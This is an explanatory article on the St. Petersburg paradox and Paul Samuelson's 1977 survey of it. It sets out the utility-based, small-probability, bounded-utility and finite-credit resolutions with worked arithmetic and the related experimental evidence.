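# Paul Samuelson's 1977 Survey of the St. Petersburg Paradox

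## The game, the article and the answers given before 1934

The St. Petersburg paradox is a puzzle in probability theory and economics about what a gamble is worth. The gamble is a coin game whose average winnings are infinite by the usual calculation, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. Mathematicians, and later economists and philosophers, have argued over it since 1713. The American economist Paul Samuelson reviewed their answers in *St. Petersburg Paradoxes* (1977), a 32-page article in the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

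### The game

The game has two players, traditionally called Peter and Paul. Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and in general 2^(n−1) ducats if it comes on toss n. The problem is how much Paul should pay Peter to play once.

The usual rule prices a gamble at its expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Heads comes for the first time on toss n with probability 1/2^n, so toss n contributes

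1/2^n × 2^(n−1) = 1/2

ducat, whatever n is. The prize doubles as its chance halves, and the two changes cancel. The expected value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 and so on without end. Forty tosses bring the sum to 20 ducats, two million tosses bring it to a million, and no finite price is too high.

Yet the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote in 1728 that no person of good sense would give 20 ducats to play. Half of all games pay a single ducat, fifteen in sixteen pay 8 ducats or less, and the average game lasts two tosses. If Paul paid 20 ducats, he would need five tails in a row, a chance of 1 in 32, to get his money back.

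### Samuelson's survey and its gaps

Samuelson opened by remarking that the paradox had occupied "the veritable who's who in probability and the social sciences", and he was surprised to find that nobody had written "anything like a complete survey of the subject" (both quoted in Vivian, 2003, *Solving Daniel Bernoulli's St Petersburg Paradox*). The second claim needs some qualification, because Isaac Todhunter's history of probability had outlined the debate in 1865, Emanuel Czuber had written an article on the problem in 1882, and Karl Menger had published a long study in 1934. But these all came before economists rebuilt utility theory in the 1940s and 1950s, and Samuelson could review the old answers after that work was done. He also made some small corrections about who deserved credit, objecting, for instance, that tracing expected value to Pascal and Fermat slights their predecessors.

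The article became a standard reference. Peters (2011), who proposed a different kind of resolution, refers readers to Menger and Samuelson for the earlier ones. The sharpest complaint about its coverage comes from Salov (2014), in *"The Gibbon of Math History". Who Invented the St. Petersburg Paradox?*. Menger and Samuelson both missed a 1925 paper on the game by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, and Salov points out that Samuelson cited a history of probability whose bibliography would have led him to it in one more step.

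Later historians have also filled in how the problem began. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician and jurist in Basel, posed it on 9 September 1713 in a letter to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. His letters are available in English in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In his version, a player threw a die until a six came up, and the prizes could follow several progressions, including 1, 2, 4, 8. Montmort replied that the sums presented no difficulty, and Nicolaus wrote back in February 1714 that Montmort ought to have tried them. Let x be the expected value of the doubling game. The first throw has a one in six chance of ending the game and paying 1 coin. Otherwise the player faces the same game with every prize doubled, worth 2x. So x = (1 + 5 × 2x)/6, which gives x = −1/4, an impossible value for a game whose prizes are all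 positive. The algebra fails because the expected value is infinite.

Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The paradox is named after St. Petersburg because Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, then a professor at the Imperial Academy there, published his solution in the Academy's journal in 1738. Samuelson explained the name the same way.

### Counting satisfaction instead of ducats

Cramer wrote to Nicolaus that the mathematicians were wrong to value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. Economists now call this second kind of value utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

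To get a figure Cramer needed a rule connecting the two, and he tried the square root, on which 40 million ducats give twice the pleasure of 10 million. (The same letter also tried out a ceiling on utility.) The game's expected utility becomes

½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … = 1.707.

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before, so the sum converges to 1.707, whereas the earlier sum grew without limit. This figure measures satisfaction, so to get a price Paul must square it, which gives about 2.9 ducats. Cramer did not put much weight on the square root itself. He doubted that any exact rule could be right, and wanted only to show that a sensible man had no reason to offer an infinite price.

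Cramer's calculation does not depend on how rich Paul is. Daniel Bernoulli, who reached his own answer independently, made wealth central to it. His 1738 paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), begins with a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both are right, a rule based only on the ticket cannot give the correct answer for both men.

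He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so one more ducat is worth ten times as much to the owner of 100 ducats as to the owner of 1,000. Adding up such small gains makes utility the logarithm of total wealth. Under this rule, even a fair bet leaves a person worse off. A man with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin will end with either 50 or 150. That prospect is worth √(50 × 150) ducats to him, a little under 87, which is about 13 less than he had before the bet.

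The coin game is simplest for a Paul who owns nothing. His wealth afterwards is just his prize, and his expected utility is

½ log 1 + ¼ log 2 + ⅛ log 4 + 1/16 log 8 + …

Since log 4 is 2 log 2, log 8 is 3 log 2 and so on, and log 1 is zero, this equals log 2 multiplied by

1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 + …

That series can be split into simpler ones. Taking one unit from every numerator gives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. Taking a second unit from every numerator that has one left gives 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The next round gives 1/8, the next 1/16, and so on, so the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Expected utility is therefore log 2, the utility of having exactly 2 ducats. Since a penniless Paul cannot buy a turn, the 2 ducats are the price at which he should sell one that someone has given him. Bernoulli saw that the buying price differs slightly from this selling price, and that the difference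 becomes negligible for a large fortune.

If Paul already has some wealth, he adds each prize to it before taking the logarithm. Bernoulli found that the game is then worth about 3 ducats to someone who has 10, about 4 to someone who has 100 and about 6 to someone who has 1,000. Once a fortune is large, doubling it adds only about half a ducat to the game's value, so Paul would need well over 250 billion ducats for 20 to be a reasonable price.

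So both utility rules bring the price down to the few ducats that people actually offer. Menger showed in 1934 that this success depends on the particular prizes, because expected utility becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough.

Nicolaus was not persuaded by either man, and his reasons are better than their later obscurity suggests. He wrote to his cousin in 1732 that the theory was ingenious but did not solve the problem. He had asked, as a judge might, what one player fairly owes another for the advantage the game gives him. Daniel might be right about the poor man's question and still leave this one open, because the pleasure Paul takes in money does not settle what is fair. Nicolaus had disputed the psychology with Cramer in 1728. He wrote that ordinary people turn down the game because they see that they will almost certainly lose most of the stake, and they treat the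 chance of a great win as no chance at all. They never get as far as thinking about millions, so their reason is not that a hundred million ducats would please them scarcely more than ten million.

### Counting small chances as nothing

Nicolaus's own answer predates both theories of utility. In 1714 he told Montmort that cases with a very small probability should count as null, however much they might pay. The idea came from his uncle Jacob Bernoulli, whose treatise on probability appeared in 1713. Jacob called a thing morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is only as large as that difference. He wanted magistrates to set the threshold for moral certainty, at 99/100 or perhaps 999/1,000, so that all judges would use the same standard.

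Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, argues that economists have largely neglected this line of thought, and that Nicolaus designed the game to find the level for games of chance. The letters partly support the claim about Nicolaus. By February 1714 he plainly saw the problem as evidence for negligible chances, but when he first posed it he wrote only that Montmort would find something "most curious" in it.

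Nicolaus tried to infer the level at which people treat a chance as zero from Cramer's remark about 20 ducats. He reasoned that someone who refuses to pay 20 must regard every larger prize as impossible to win. Those prizes begin at 32 ducats, and their chances (1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on) add up to 1/32. In 1728 he therefore set chances of 1/32 and below to zero. That also removed the 16-ducat prize, which has a chance of 1/32, and left the game with a value of 2 ducats. By 1732 he had put the 16-ducat prize back and dropped only chances of 1/64 and below, which gives 2½. The reasoning is circular, because he took the threshold from people's refusal to pay 20 ducats and so cannot use it to explain that refusal.

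Others chose different thresholds below which a chance could be ignored. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert thought nobody would risk a fair amount of money on a chance of 1/128 or less. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon based his threshold on daily life. His mortality tables put a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day at about 1 in 10,000, and he observed that such a man does not fear it. He made this argument in a 1777 work, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Because the fear of death is much stronger than any hope of money, Buffon thought a higher threshold of about 1 in 1,000 would do for wagers. Daniel Bernoulli liked the idea but wanted 1 in 100,000.

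Since each toss that counts is worth half a ducat, every threshold turns directly into a price.

| Proposed by | Chances set to zero | Last toss that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1732 | 1/64 and below | 5th | 2½ ducats |
| d'Alembert, 1764 | 1/128 and below | 6th | 3 ducats |
| Buffon, for money | below 1/1,024 | 10th | 5 ducats |
| Buffon, in general | 1/10,000 and below | 13th | 6½ ducats |
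| Daniel Bernoulli, 1762 | 1/100,000 and below | 16th | 8 ducats |

Nicolaus himself objected that any such threshold is arbitrary, since a chance of 1/100 hardly deserves to count as nothing if one of 1/99 does not. Cramer used this objection in his reply to argue for utility. He wrote that he could ask himself how much wealth would leave him fully content, but had no way of fixing the point at which a probability becomes zero. The choice of threshold matters little in this game. The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but the prices differ by a factor of only about three, because the prizes only double. If the prizes quadrupled, each further toss would add twice as much as the last, and the price would depend almost entirely on the threshold.

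A deeper difficulty is that small chances add up. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a negligible chance of winning, yet one of them wins. Whether an outcome counts as morally impossible therefore depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, and the idea of moral impossibility includes no rule for dividing them. Nicolaus's hesitation over the 16-ducat prize is a small example, since he first applied to a single prize a level he had derived from a group of prizes.

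### Buffon's trials

Buffon also ran an experiment in which a child played the game 2,048 times. According to the translators' table, 494 games ended on the second toss, 232 on the third, and six on the ninth, which paid 256 écus each. (The table prints 1,060 for games that ended on the first toss, but its totals require 1,061.) The winnings came to 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91 a game, and Buffon concluded that about 5 was a fair price.

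The average depends on how many games the child plays. In 2,048 games, one expects about 1,024 to end on the first toss, 512 on the second, and so on down to a single game on the eleventh. Each of those eleven groups adds half an écu to the average, for a total of 5½. Doubling the number of games would add one more group and another half écu. William Feller proved in 1945 that the fair price per game over n games grows as half the base-2 logarithm of n. Later repetitions fit the rule well. Fourteen runs the size of Buffon's, which Neugebauer reports from Jacques Dutka's history, averaged 7.3 against a predicted 7.4. A thousand runs on a computer averaged 9.8, compared with about 10.5 under the rule.

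Vivian takes this growth to mean that there never was a paradox, because the expected value is infinite only when the game is played infinitely often, and a Paul who may play only once should not be asked to pay for infinitely many games. But this confuses the expected value with the average that a player can count on seeing. That average grows with repetition, while the prizes and chances of a single game fix the expected value, however often the game is played. One can fairly conclude that expected value is a poor guide to a single game, but Nicolaus had already made that complaint.

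Samuelson's survey omits a neglected paper in which Khinchin proved that the ordinary average of the winnings grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of games, twenty years before Feller's sharper result. Khinchin also showed that the geometric mean of the winnings, which for n games is the nth root of their product, settles at 2 ducats over a long series. This is exactly Daniel Bernoulli's price for a penniless Paul, since averaging logarithms and taking a geometric mean are the same operation. Readers of the survey therefore miss a link between utility and repeated play, although Khinchin's results would not have told them what one game is worth.

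### Do people ignore the long runs?

Neugebauer tested Nicolaus's claim about ordinary people by selling shortened games. Capping the number of tosses limits the largest prize to an amount the experimenter can actually pay. If buyers ignore remote chances, raising the cap beyond some point should no longer affect their offers.

In Hanover in 2007 Neugebauer auctioned the game to 137 economics students, who bid their own money. The winner paid the second-highest bid and played on the spot. Some students bid for a game with a top prize of 250, 1,000 or 10,000 euros, and others for a game with no stated limit. Each group's median bid was between 1.50 and about 2 euros, with no significant difference between the groups. To find where offers stop rising, Neugebauer and two student researchers then questioned 361 people, mostly students, at a university restaurant. The median offer was 1 euro for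 a game with a top prize of 10 euros, 2 euros when the top prize was 16, and 3 euros when it was 32. It stayed at 3 for top prizes of 50, 100 and 1,000. Of the 99 people who named 5 euros or more, only 19 bought the game when the researchers offered it for 5. But auctions for real money among students in Granada produced a similar pattern. Median bids there were 1.10 euros with a top prize of 16 and 1.58 with a top prize of 32, and bids for games with higher top prizes were not significantly higher.

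Neugebauer concludes that people behave as if chances smaller than 1/32 were zero, which is close to the threshold Nicolaus had set. The bids did rise little as the top prize grew, but this supports a threshold less than it seems to, because diminishing utility predicts nearly the same pattern. Under Cramer's square-root rule, raising the top prize from 32 to 1,024 euros raises the price only from 2.50 to 2.84 euros. The Granada bids for those two games had medians of 1.58 and 2.00 euros and averages of 2.06 and 2.12, and individual bids varied so much that a comparison of this size had less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as Cramer's. Neugebauer gets a much higher figure by pooling all his comparisons, but many of them share a group of bidders and so are not independent. He is right that a ceiling on utility at 32 euros would be absurd, but utility can rise more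 and more slowly without such a ceiling. His restaurant survey gives this explanation some support, since people with higher incomes offered more, as Daniel Bernoulli would have expected. Nicolaus allowed in 1732 that the full answer might need both diminishing utility and the neglect of small chances.

All of these offers came from buyers, for whom a long run of tails would be good fortune, though unlikely. Samuelson thought the rule did not simply carry over to misfortune. In a passage that Neugebauer quotes, Samuelson said he might reasonably ignore the chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but that nobody rational would treat "the small probability of a great disaster" the same way. Peter faces that kind of risk because he has to pay for the thirtieth tail.

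## Bounded utility: Menger's argument and Samuelson's judgement of it

Before trying the square root in his 1728 letter, Cramer made the simpler suggestion that beyond some very large sum, more money would give him no more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes him as putting that sum at "10 or 20 million coins". For the arithmetic he chose 2^24 (16,777,216) ducats, counting each ducat up to that sum at full value and ignoring any beyond it.

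The prize reaches 2^24 ducats on toss 25. Each of the first 25 tosses still contributes half a ducat, for a total of 12½. The chance that all 25 come up tails is 1/2^25, and any longer run is worth the same 2^24 ducats to Paul. The longer runs therefore contribute 2^24/2^25, or another half, which brings the value of the game to 13 ducats.

This is still several times what people offer. A ceiling of 2^k ducats gives a price of k/2 + 1, so Cramer would have needed a ceiling of 16 ducats to bring the price down to 3. He also admitted that his assumption was not strictly true, since 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. He therefore turned to the square root, which gives a more believable price but has no ceiling.

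### Slow growth and a ceiling

The square root and the logarithm both rise more and more slowly, but neither has an upper limit, so a large enough sum of money can reach any level of utility. With the base-2 logarithm, for example, 1,024 ducats have a utility of 10 and 2^1000 ducats have a utility of 1,000.

Utility is bounded if there is a level it cannot exceed, however large the sum of money. It can keep rising below that level, unlike Cramer's, which went flat. Suppose the utility of x ducats is x/(x + 1,000). Then 1,000 ducats have a utility of 0.5, 9,000 have 0.9 and 99,000 have 0.99. More money is always better, but utility never reaches 1. An even chance of any fortune, with nothing otherwise, therefore has an expected utility below 0.5 and is worse than 1,000 ducats for certain.

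### Menger's argument

The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed why the difference matters. According to Peters (2011), who re-examined his argument, Menger worked it out in 1923, presented it in 1927 and published it in 1934.

Suppose that Paul's utility has no ceiling. Then some prize has a utility of at least 2 for him, another has at least 4, another at least 8, and in general, for every n, some prize has a utility of at least 2^n. Let Peter offer that prize for heads on toss n. Toss n then contributes at least

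1/2^n × 2^n = 1

to expected utility, whatever n is. The total is at least 1 + 1 + 1 and so on without end, and the paradox is back, this time in utility instead of ducats. Samuelson called a game of this kind a super-Petersburg game.

Prizes of 4^n ducats are enough to restore the paradox under Cramer's square-root utility, because the square root of 4^n is 2^n. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility requires larger prizes, so Menger's multiply Paul's whole fortune by e^(2^n), where e is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of e^(2^n) is 2^n.

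| First heads on toss | Chance | Paul's fortune is multiplied by | Gain in utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

If utility is bounded above, no game of this kind can have infinite expected utility. Expected utility is an average, so if no outcome has a utility above some number B, the average cannot be above B either.

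The prizes need not be money, so it doesn't matter that sums this large would soon leave nothing more to buy. The economist Robert Aumann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested as prizes entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that might have spectacular results. Menger's argument requires only that, for every level of utility, Paul can conceive of something that reaches it.

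### Why Arrow wanted a floor as well

A ceiling on utility limits only gains. Suppose instead that Paul loses 2^n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible toss then contributes −1 to his expected utility, which is therefore minus infinity, and he should accept any certain loss to get out of playing.

Bernoulli's logarithmic utility has this problem even without enormous sums, because it falls without limit as a fortune shrinks towards nothing. If the first heads, on toss n, divides Paul's fortune by e^(2^n), he keeps about 13.5 per cent of it half the time and about 1.8 per cent a quarter of the time. By the logarithmic rule, he should give up 99.9999 per cent of his fortune for certain rather than play. No loss exceeds the fortune he already has, so the problem remains however little money there is in the world, unless he is sure of keeping a last coin. Square-root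 utility is unbounded only above, because it stops at zero when the money runs out.

If utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, a game may have no expected utility at all, not even an infinite one. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek gave an example in 2004, the Pasadena game. Paul wins 2^n/n units of utility if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and loses 2^n/n if it comes on an even one. The contributions to expected utility are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can give any total.

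*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) reports a 1970 theorem by the American economist Kenneth Arrow that any utility function meeting the conditions of expected utility theory must be bounded above and below. The result depends mostly on the continuity condition. If Paul ranks B between A and C, continuity requires some probability at which he finds a mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Suppose A is 1 ducat, B is 2 ducats and C is a super-Petersburg game. Paul prefers any positive chance of playing the game to 2 ducats, but with no chance of playing he has only 1 ducat, which is worse. No probability therefore makes the mixture exactly as good as 2 ducats.

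The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, saying that the best-known sets of axioms for expected utility all require bounded utility. That depends on which gambles the axioms cover. If they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, a person can value every extra ducat equally, without limit, and still satisfy them all.

### What Samuelson thought of it

In passages that Peters quotes, Samuelson described Menger's paper as the first great advance on the problem since 1738, a "quantum jump in analysis", and as "a modern classic that stands above all criticism".

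In the same few pages, Samuelson also criticized Menger's wording. He would have been "a bit more sparing" with five of Menger's phrases, including "if he is sane" and "no normal person would risk his total fortune". Peters takes this as a complaint about style. It also bears on the argument, because the algebra proves only that a person with unbounded utility will value some game above every sure sum. To conclude that people's utility is bounded, Menger had to add the premise that no sane or normal person values a game so highly, and he did so in these phrases.

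It is not obvious how much of Menger's conclusion Samuelson shared. He plainly accepted the mathematics, since he wrote that "one can always fabricate a Super-Petersburg game" against a utility function like Bernoulli's. He also seems to have believed that real people's utility has a ceiling. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, cite him for the view that finite bounds are psychologically plausible. The evidence that he thought a rational person's utility must be bounded is much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to his article after quoting Arrow's view that a rational agent's utility should be bounded, but it doesn't attribute that view to Samuelson, and his unease about "sane" and "normal" is evidence against it. That unease probably didn't come from a general reluctance to talk about rationality, since he was willing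 to say what rational people do about great disasters.

The bids that Hayden and Platt collected show no sign of a ceiling. Their 220 respondents, most of them online, offered a median of $1.50 for a hypothetical game with a first prize of $1. The researchers also asked about games that began at 1 cent, 50 cents and $4. Under a ceiling like Cramer's, the 1-cent game can double between eight and nine more times than the $4 game before reaching the ceiling. Each extra doubling is worth half the first prize, so as a multiple of the first prize, offers for the 1-cent game should have been higher by more than four. Instead, offers stayed near one and a half times the first prize in every game. Hayden and Platt think that people bid the median prize. If so, people do not consider sums near any ceiling, and their bids are not evidence of whether they have one.

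### The dispute over the ticket price

Peters argues that Menger made a mathematical mistake and that Samuelson repeated it. Peters's own solution, in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), sets utility aside and calculates how fast a player's wealth would grow over a long series of games. But his formula is the same as the expected change in logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound. If Menger was right, the formula is open to his objection to unbounded utility.

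One of Samuelson's complaints is about Menger's choice of prizes. Even heads on the first toss leaves Paul with about 7.4 times his original fortune, before he pays for the ticket. Paul therefore cannot lose even if he stakes everything he owns, and Menger was wrong to think it obvious that nobody would do so. Samuelson's complaint is correct, but the example is easy to repair. If Peter pays nothing unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, a chance of about one in a million, and pays Menger's prizes after that, each later toss still adds 1 to expected utility. Expected utility is therefore still infinite, but Paul now loses his stake almost every time.

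The more serious complaint is that Menger forgot the cost of the ticket. When Paul owns W ducats and pays P of them, he gives up ln(W/(W − P)) in logarithmic utility, and this loss grows without limit as P approaches W. Peters compares the two infinities by stopping Menger's original game after n tosses and returning the ticket price if no heads has come up. The expected gain is then n, and it balances the loss when

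P = W(1 − e^(−n)).

The price is 63 per cent of Paul's fortune for one toss, 95 per cent for three and 99.3 per cent for five. It never reaches W, however many tosses Peter allows.

This corrects Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that the player would pay any finite amount, but it does little to defend the logarithm. If the number of tosses is unlimited, the gain is infinite and the loss is finite at every price below W. Paul should then pay 99.99 per cent of his fortune for the repaired game, which gives him a one-in-a-million chance of winning anything. Peters concedes that real people would be ill-advised to take his formula literally in games like Menger's. The formula assumes that they can play repeatedly, but such a game would come along at most once in a lifetime.

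Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, answered by removing the ticket price. Suppose someone offers Paul a choice of two gifts: a turn at the super-Petersburg game or a sum of money. Any sum of money, however large, has finite utility, so he takes the game. Because he pays nothing for it, he has no loss to set against the infinite gain.

Varma also pointed out that Samuelson had separated the two questions in a footnote. Let U be Paul's utility and X_i his prize if heads first comes on toss i. The most he would pay to play is the f that satisfies

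U(W) = Σ 2^(−i) U(W − f + X_i),

while the sum that would make him as well off as a free turn is the f* that satisfies

U(W + f*) = Σ 2^(−i) U(W + X_i).

For a person with logarithmic utility, f cannot exceed his wealth plus the smallest prize, but in Menger's game no finite f* is large enough. Peters called Samuelson's sentence incorrect, but it was right because it is about "the compensation Paul needs", which is f*.

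Another of Varma's objections is less successful. He replaced the series of tosses with a single random number between 0 and 1, so that the game would take no time and a theory based on time could not apply to it. But Peters had already assumed that each game is instantaneous. The time in his theory is the time over which a person plays many games.

### Is it irrational to have no ceiling?

Menger's conclusion still depends on the judgement that no sensible person would prefer the game to every sure sum, and someone with unbounded utility can reply that they do prefer it. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) look for an objection to unbounded utility that does not depend on anyone's opinion about the game's price.

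Their example is Lin, who values every extra ducat equally, without limit, so the ordinary St. Petersburg game is enough to cause trouble. Lin owns a ticket for the game. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game and to add 100 ducats. The trip costs 50 ducats, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's game has already finished, with heads on the fourth toss and a prize of 8 ducats. The swap would now bring her 108 ducats, but her own game is still undecided and her ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 ducats poorer. She would have refused the swap after any other result too, because every prize is finite. She would therefore have been better off staying home, whatever the results of the two games.

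Planning ahead does not protect Lin either. Suppose the stranger will visit her, tell her the result of her own game, and then offer the swap for a fee of 100 ducats. Lin knows she will accept whatever the result is. But the swap looks like a bad deal to her now, so she pays 50 ducats to avoid meeting the stranger and learning what her ticket is worth.

Russell and Isaacs trace both stories to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a person who would prefer one option to another whichever of several cases holds should prefer it before she knows which one holds. Savage's principle covers finite lists of cases. Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinite lists and call the extended version the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Lin violates the extended version. Given any result of the stranger's game, she prefers her own ticket, and given any result of her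 own game, she prefers the stranger's, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

If Lin accepts Savage's principle but refuses the extension, Russell and Isaacs reply that the same reasons support both. People who violate either one can end up following plans that are sure to turn out worse than another plan they had, paying to stay ignorant, and rejecting advice from a better-informed friend who shares their tastes. Infinite lists of cases are also ordinary, since nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything that might be there. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that when infinities are involved, rationality does not always forbid dominated options, which are sure to turn out worse than some other option. Their point holds when every available option is worse than some other one, because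 a person has to choose something. Lin, however, could have stayed at home, and no other plan was sure to do better than that. The reply is good against anybody who accepts Savage's principle for the reasons given, as most decision theorists do, but not against the minority who reject the principle even for finite lists.

Expected utility with a ceiling and a floor satisfies the extended principle, but Russell and Isaacs show that the principle requires slightly less than this. It rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline, but it allows some infinite values. Their example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so the slightest increase in her chance of the aquarium outweighs any change in her chance of the park.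 Ordinary numbers cannot represent her preferences, but with only three outcomes, her prospects cannot keep doubling in value endlessly. For a person whose utilities are ordinary numbers, the requirement is equivalent to Arrow's two bounds.

Aumann argued separately for a ceiling on utility, without using an infinite game. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument, if utility is unbounded, then for any chance, however small, there is some prize that makes a gamble at that chance better than a long and happy life. If the life has a utility of 100 and the losing outcome has 0, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough once the prize has a utility of more than 100 billion. Aumann found this very unreasonable. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* proposes avoiding this conclusion by giving the long and happy life itself infinite utility. But then the smallest improvement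 in the chance of such a life outweighs every finite pleasure, so a person with these utilities would never cross a road to buy an ice cream if crossing reduced that chance at all.

### A ceiling chosen to fit

Menger criticised Bernoulli's logarithm as ad hoc, and the same complaint applies to a ceiling on utility. Arrow wrote of bounded utility in 1970 that "such an assumption is needed to avoid" the paradox (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but that is a poor reason to believe the assumption. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, regards the various solutions as disguised attempts to supply the missing behavioural justification for bounded utility.

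Russell and Isaacs also find the usual justifications for bounded utility unconvincing. They doubt that real people's wants are clearly limited, and think that such a limit would not settle what a rational person could want. They also distrust intuitions about tiny chances of huge prizes, because people are bad at grasping large numbers. In one well-known experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. This difficulty also counts against Menger's appeals to the normal person. Russell and Isaacs's own argument is not ad hoc, since it starts from a principle that decision theorists already use for other purposes. But it shows only that utility has a ceiling, and does not help to locate it.

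In Cramer's coin game the height of the ceiling hardly matters. Raising it about a thousandfold, from 2^24 to 2^34 ducats, only moves the price from 13 to 18 ducats. The ceiling matters a great deal if the prizes start at 1 ducat and quadruple. That game is worth about 6,100 ducats to a Paul with the lower ceiling and about 197,000 to a Paul with the higher one, although it pays a single ducat half the time. If Paul values prizes by their square root up to the ceiling, the game is worth 49 ducats with the lower ceiling and about 90 with the higher one.

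## Finite credit, and why nobody would sell the game

Cramer, Bernoulli and Menger all looked for the answer in how Paul values the game. They assumed that Peter would sell it to him and pay whatever he won. But Peter may be unable to pay the largest prizes, in which case the game Paul is buying has a finite value. Samuelson argued in 1960 that a Peter who could pay would refuse to sell. Later writers often conflate these two arguments, although they make opposite assumptions about whether Peter can pay.

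### What Peter can pay

Suppose Peter owns 2^N ducats and hands over everything if he owes more than that. His fortune then limits the prizes just as Cramer's ceiling limited Paul's pleasure in them, and the arithmetic is the same. Each of the first N + 1 tosses contributes half a ducat, and all longer runs together contribute another half. The game is therefore worth

(N + 1)/2 + 1/2 = N/2 + 1

ducats.

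| Peter's fortune in ducats | Value of the game |
|---|---|
| 2^20, about a million | 11 ducats |
| 2^30, about a billion | 16 ducats |
| 2^40, about a trillion | 21 ducats |
| 10^80, roughly one for every atom in the universe | 134 ducats |

Doubling Peter's fortune raises N by one and so adds only half a ducat.

The French mathematician Alexis Fontaine pointed out in 1754 that any seller's means are finite. Buffon added that if the first 29 tosses were all tails, all the money in the kingdom of France would not cover the prize. If Peter had that much money, the formula would value the game at about 15 ducats. Siméon-Denis Poisson gave a general rule in 1837. Neugebauer reports Poisson's value as N/2, which is one ducat too low under the terms above because it leaves out the half ducat for toss N + 1 and the half ducat for longer runs.

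Finite credit explains why the price is finite, but not why it is so low. The game is worth 3 ducats only if Peter owns just 16, and few buyers can have thought him that poor. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives lower prices only when Paul is not rich. With logarithmic utility, Paul offers almost the same price as he would if he valued every ducat equally but thought Peter was exactly as rich as himself. If Paul has 1,000 ducats, he offers about 6 in either case.

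### Whether Paul should believe the offer

The American mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley focused on what Paul believes rather than on what Peter owns. In *The Petersburg Paradox -- A Con Game?* (1972), he argued that no rational person would believe the promised payoff, although the usual calculation assumes that Paul does. Shapley concluded that the absurdity comes from Paul's credulity, not from valuing money at face value.

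He was right that the infinite price is poor evidence against valuing money in this way. But other evidence doesn't depend on believing in a prize that nobody could pay. Bernoulli's poor man could expect to collect his 20,000 ducats if his lottery ticket won, and he still seemed wise to sell the ticket for less than its expected value.

Paul's doubts must also be of the right kind. Let c_n be the chance, in his opinion, that Peter will pay if the first heads comes on toss n, and suppose that otherwise Paul gets nothing. The game is then worth

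½(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + …).

If Paul fully trusts Peter to pay the first prize, and his trust halves with each later prize, the game is worth 1 ducat to him. If his trust falls more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the game's value is still infinite, although the first million tosses contribute only about 7 ducats.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general difficulty, which Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson raised in 2012. If Paul thinks there is any chance, however small, that Peter would pay every possible prize, the expected value is infinite again. Shapley's answer therefore requires Paul to rule this out completely. A huge but finite fortune doesn't cause this problem in the doubling game, since a one-in-a-billion chance that Peter owns 2^1000 ducats adds less than a millionth of a ducat to the price.

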